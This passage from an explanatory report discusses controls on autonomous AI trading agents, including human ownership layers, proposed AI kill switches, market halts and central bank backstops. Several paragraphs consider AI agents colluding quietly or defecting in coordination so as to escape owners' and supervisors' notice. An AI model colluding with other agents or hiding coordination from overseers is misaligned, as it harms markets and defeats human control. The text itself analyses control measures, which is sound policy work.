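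They propose handling the problem of speed by giving the fastest work to narrow automated tools while people keep control of the whole system, as nuclear reactor operators do. CME's five-second pause in 2010 fits this description. A learned model might judge a price fall better, but its complexity would also give an opponent more ways to deceive it.

Human ownership adds another layer of control. A trading agent needs an account at a broker, which needs access to an exchange and a clearing house. People own or run all of these institutions and can refuse service to an agent without understanding its reasoning. Even perfectly coordinated agents could not trade on an exchange that had disconnected their brokers. This argument is strong against shared error but weaker against quiet coordination, which would give the owners no obvious reason to intervene.

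Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to discourage badly controlled AI because its mistakes would cost too much. Knight Capital's loss gave every trading firm an incentive to control its systems, but Citigroup still made its basket error nearly ten years later. An algorithm that colludes successfully also makes money for its owner. The incentive is strongest where the firm itself pays for the harm, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation should make firms bear the costs of poor safety.

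The essay is limited here because it excludes military AI, describes what it presents as the median outcome, and puts no probabilities on the alternatives. It also concedes that a large enough company could cause a disaster before suffering the consequences of its own failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Danielsson that having a person approve every action will rarely work. They expect that the person will end up approving actions without scrutiny, or that the firm will lose business to less careful rivals. Breeden has also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Danielsson about whether simple limits will stay out of AI's reach. For now the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because the FMSB's members keep their trading limits outside the models, though those firms were describing their own controls.

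A newer survey by the Bank of England and the FCA supports this. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover financial services generally, so those for trading could be quite different.

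*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) collects several proposals from other writers for changing the market itself. Frazier credits human intervention with recovering the 2010 losses, although prices began to recover after an automatic pause.

The economist Albert "Pete" Kyle proposes that traders place a single order that fills gradually, stating the total number of shares and a maximum trading speed. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the price falls by roughly one dollar for every 80 shares sold per second. If 400 agents sold 120,000 shares evenly over a 6.5-hour day instead of within about four minutes, they would sell about five shares a second, and the price would fall by about six cents instead of about $6. The benefit depends on someone capping the speed, because a panicking agent could otherwise choose a high one. A cap would also delay investors who had a good reason to sell quickly.

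Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, suggests that institutions submit encrypted reports of their activity, so that regulators can detect dangerous totals without identifying each firm. This could help reveal quiet coordination if the reports are honest. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the number of AI models to grow and their trading to become more varied. Wang and Saxena's results give some reason to doubt that variety would prevent crashes, since mixing three models did not prevent them in their simulated market.

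### Proposals for AI-specific halts

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers and kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, along with whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Computer Weekly covered the idea under the headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, but Breeden did not announce a rule or describe a mechanism in the speech.

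In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The Bank disagreed in a letter that lawmakers published in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It said it was running simulations and scenario analysis, and working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading.

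The Bank has since used stronger language. On 30 September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wanted a kill switch in place before regulation. In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

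According to Business Quarter, the committee did not propose a new halt in its November assessment. The committee judged that the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions was still limited, and called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence. The Bank has also contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. These practices cover matters such as management oversight, testing and incident management inside firms, so they would help more with a shared error than with coordination between firms.

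In 2023, the US SEC proposed a rule on firms' use of predictive technology to address conflicts of interest between firms and their customers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The rule would not have created a market-wide AI halt.

Breeden's idea of halting only AI would still need a way to tell AI orders from other orders within seconds. Otherwise, the halt would have to stop everyone. The Financial Policy Committee has noted that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. European rules already require trading firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, which would help, but the label does not show whether the algorithm relies on a language model for its decisions.

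Stopping only AI orders could also leave human sellers without buyers if AI agents supplied most of the bids in a falling market. Korea's sidecar avoids part of this problem by blocking only program sell orders when prices fall. A test in Project Logos, the simulated market that the Bank and its partners are building, could compare a halt on AI sell orders alone with a halt on all AI orders.

Whoever operates the halt should not depend on the same AI as the firms. Danielsson and Uthemann have recommended direct links between the authorities' AI and that of private firms, so that supervisors can ask how firms would react to a shock. But Danielsson (2026) warns that authorities will probably use the same few models as the firms and share their blind spots. Such links might help officials prepare for a shared error, but the answers would be poor evidence against coordinated defection because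 they would come from the systems under suspicion.

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) presents central bank support that starts automatically at a preset trigger as the main alternative to a halt. If traders know that a central bank will prevent prices from falling more than 10%, a strategy that pays only if prices fall 15% makes no sense. The policy could discourage a run without stopping trade, but it depends on the agents wanting profit and believing the promise. Agents with another aim might keep selling, and the central bank could end up buying assets at prices that are too high. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend safeguards such as collateral requirements to limit abuse.

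### Features that other industries lack

Stock markets are unusually easy to stop because orders on each exchange pass through a matching engine that the exchange controls. The exchange's staff can refuse every order without knowing which ones came from AI. The currency market is harder to stop. Banks and platforms in many countries deal with one another directly, so a complete halt would require many operators to agree. An economy in which thousands of companies ran their own AI agents would also have no single point where they could all be stopped.

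Delayed settlement is another advantage, because it gives officials time to cancel a trade. Most actions outside markets have no such delay. If an AI agent publishes a secret or damages a machine, nobody can undo it by changing a ledger. Markets could lose this advantage if they adopted instant settlement, as many crypto markets have.

Markets also produce a public measure of trouble every second. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 can trigger a halt without anyone having to explain it. If a hospital's AI began to give slightly worse advice, there would be no comparable number, and staff might need months of patient records to notice.
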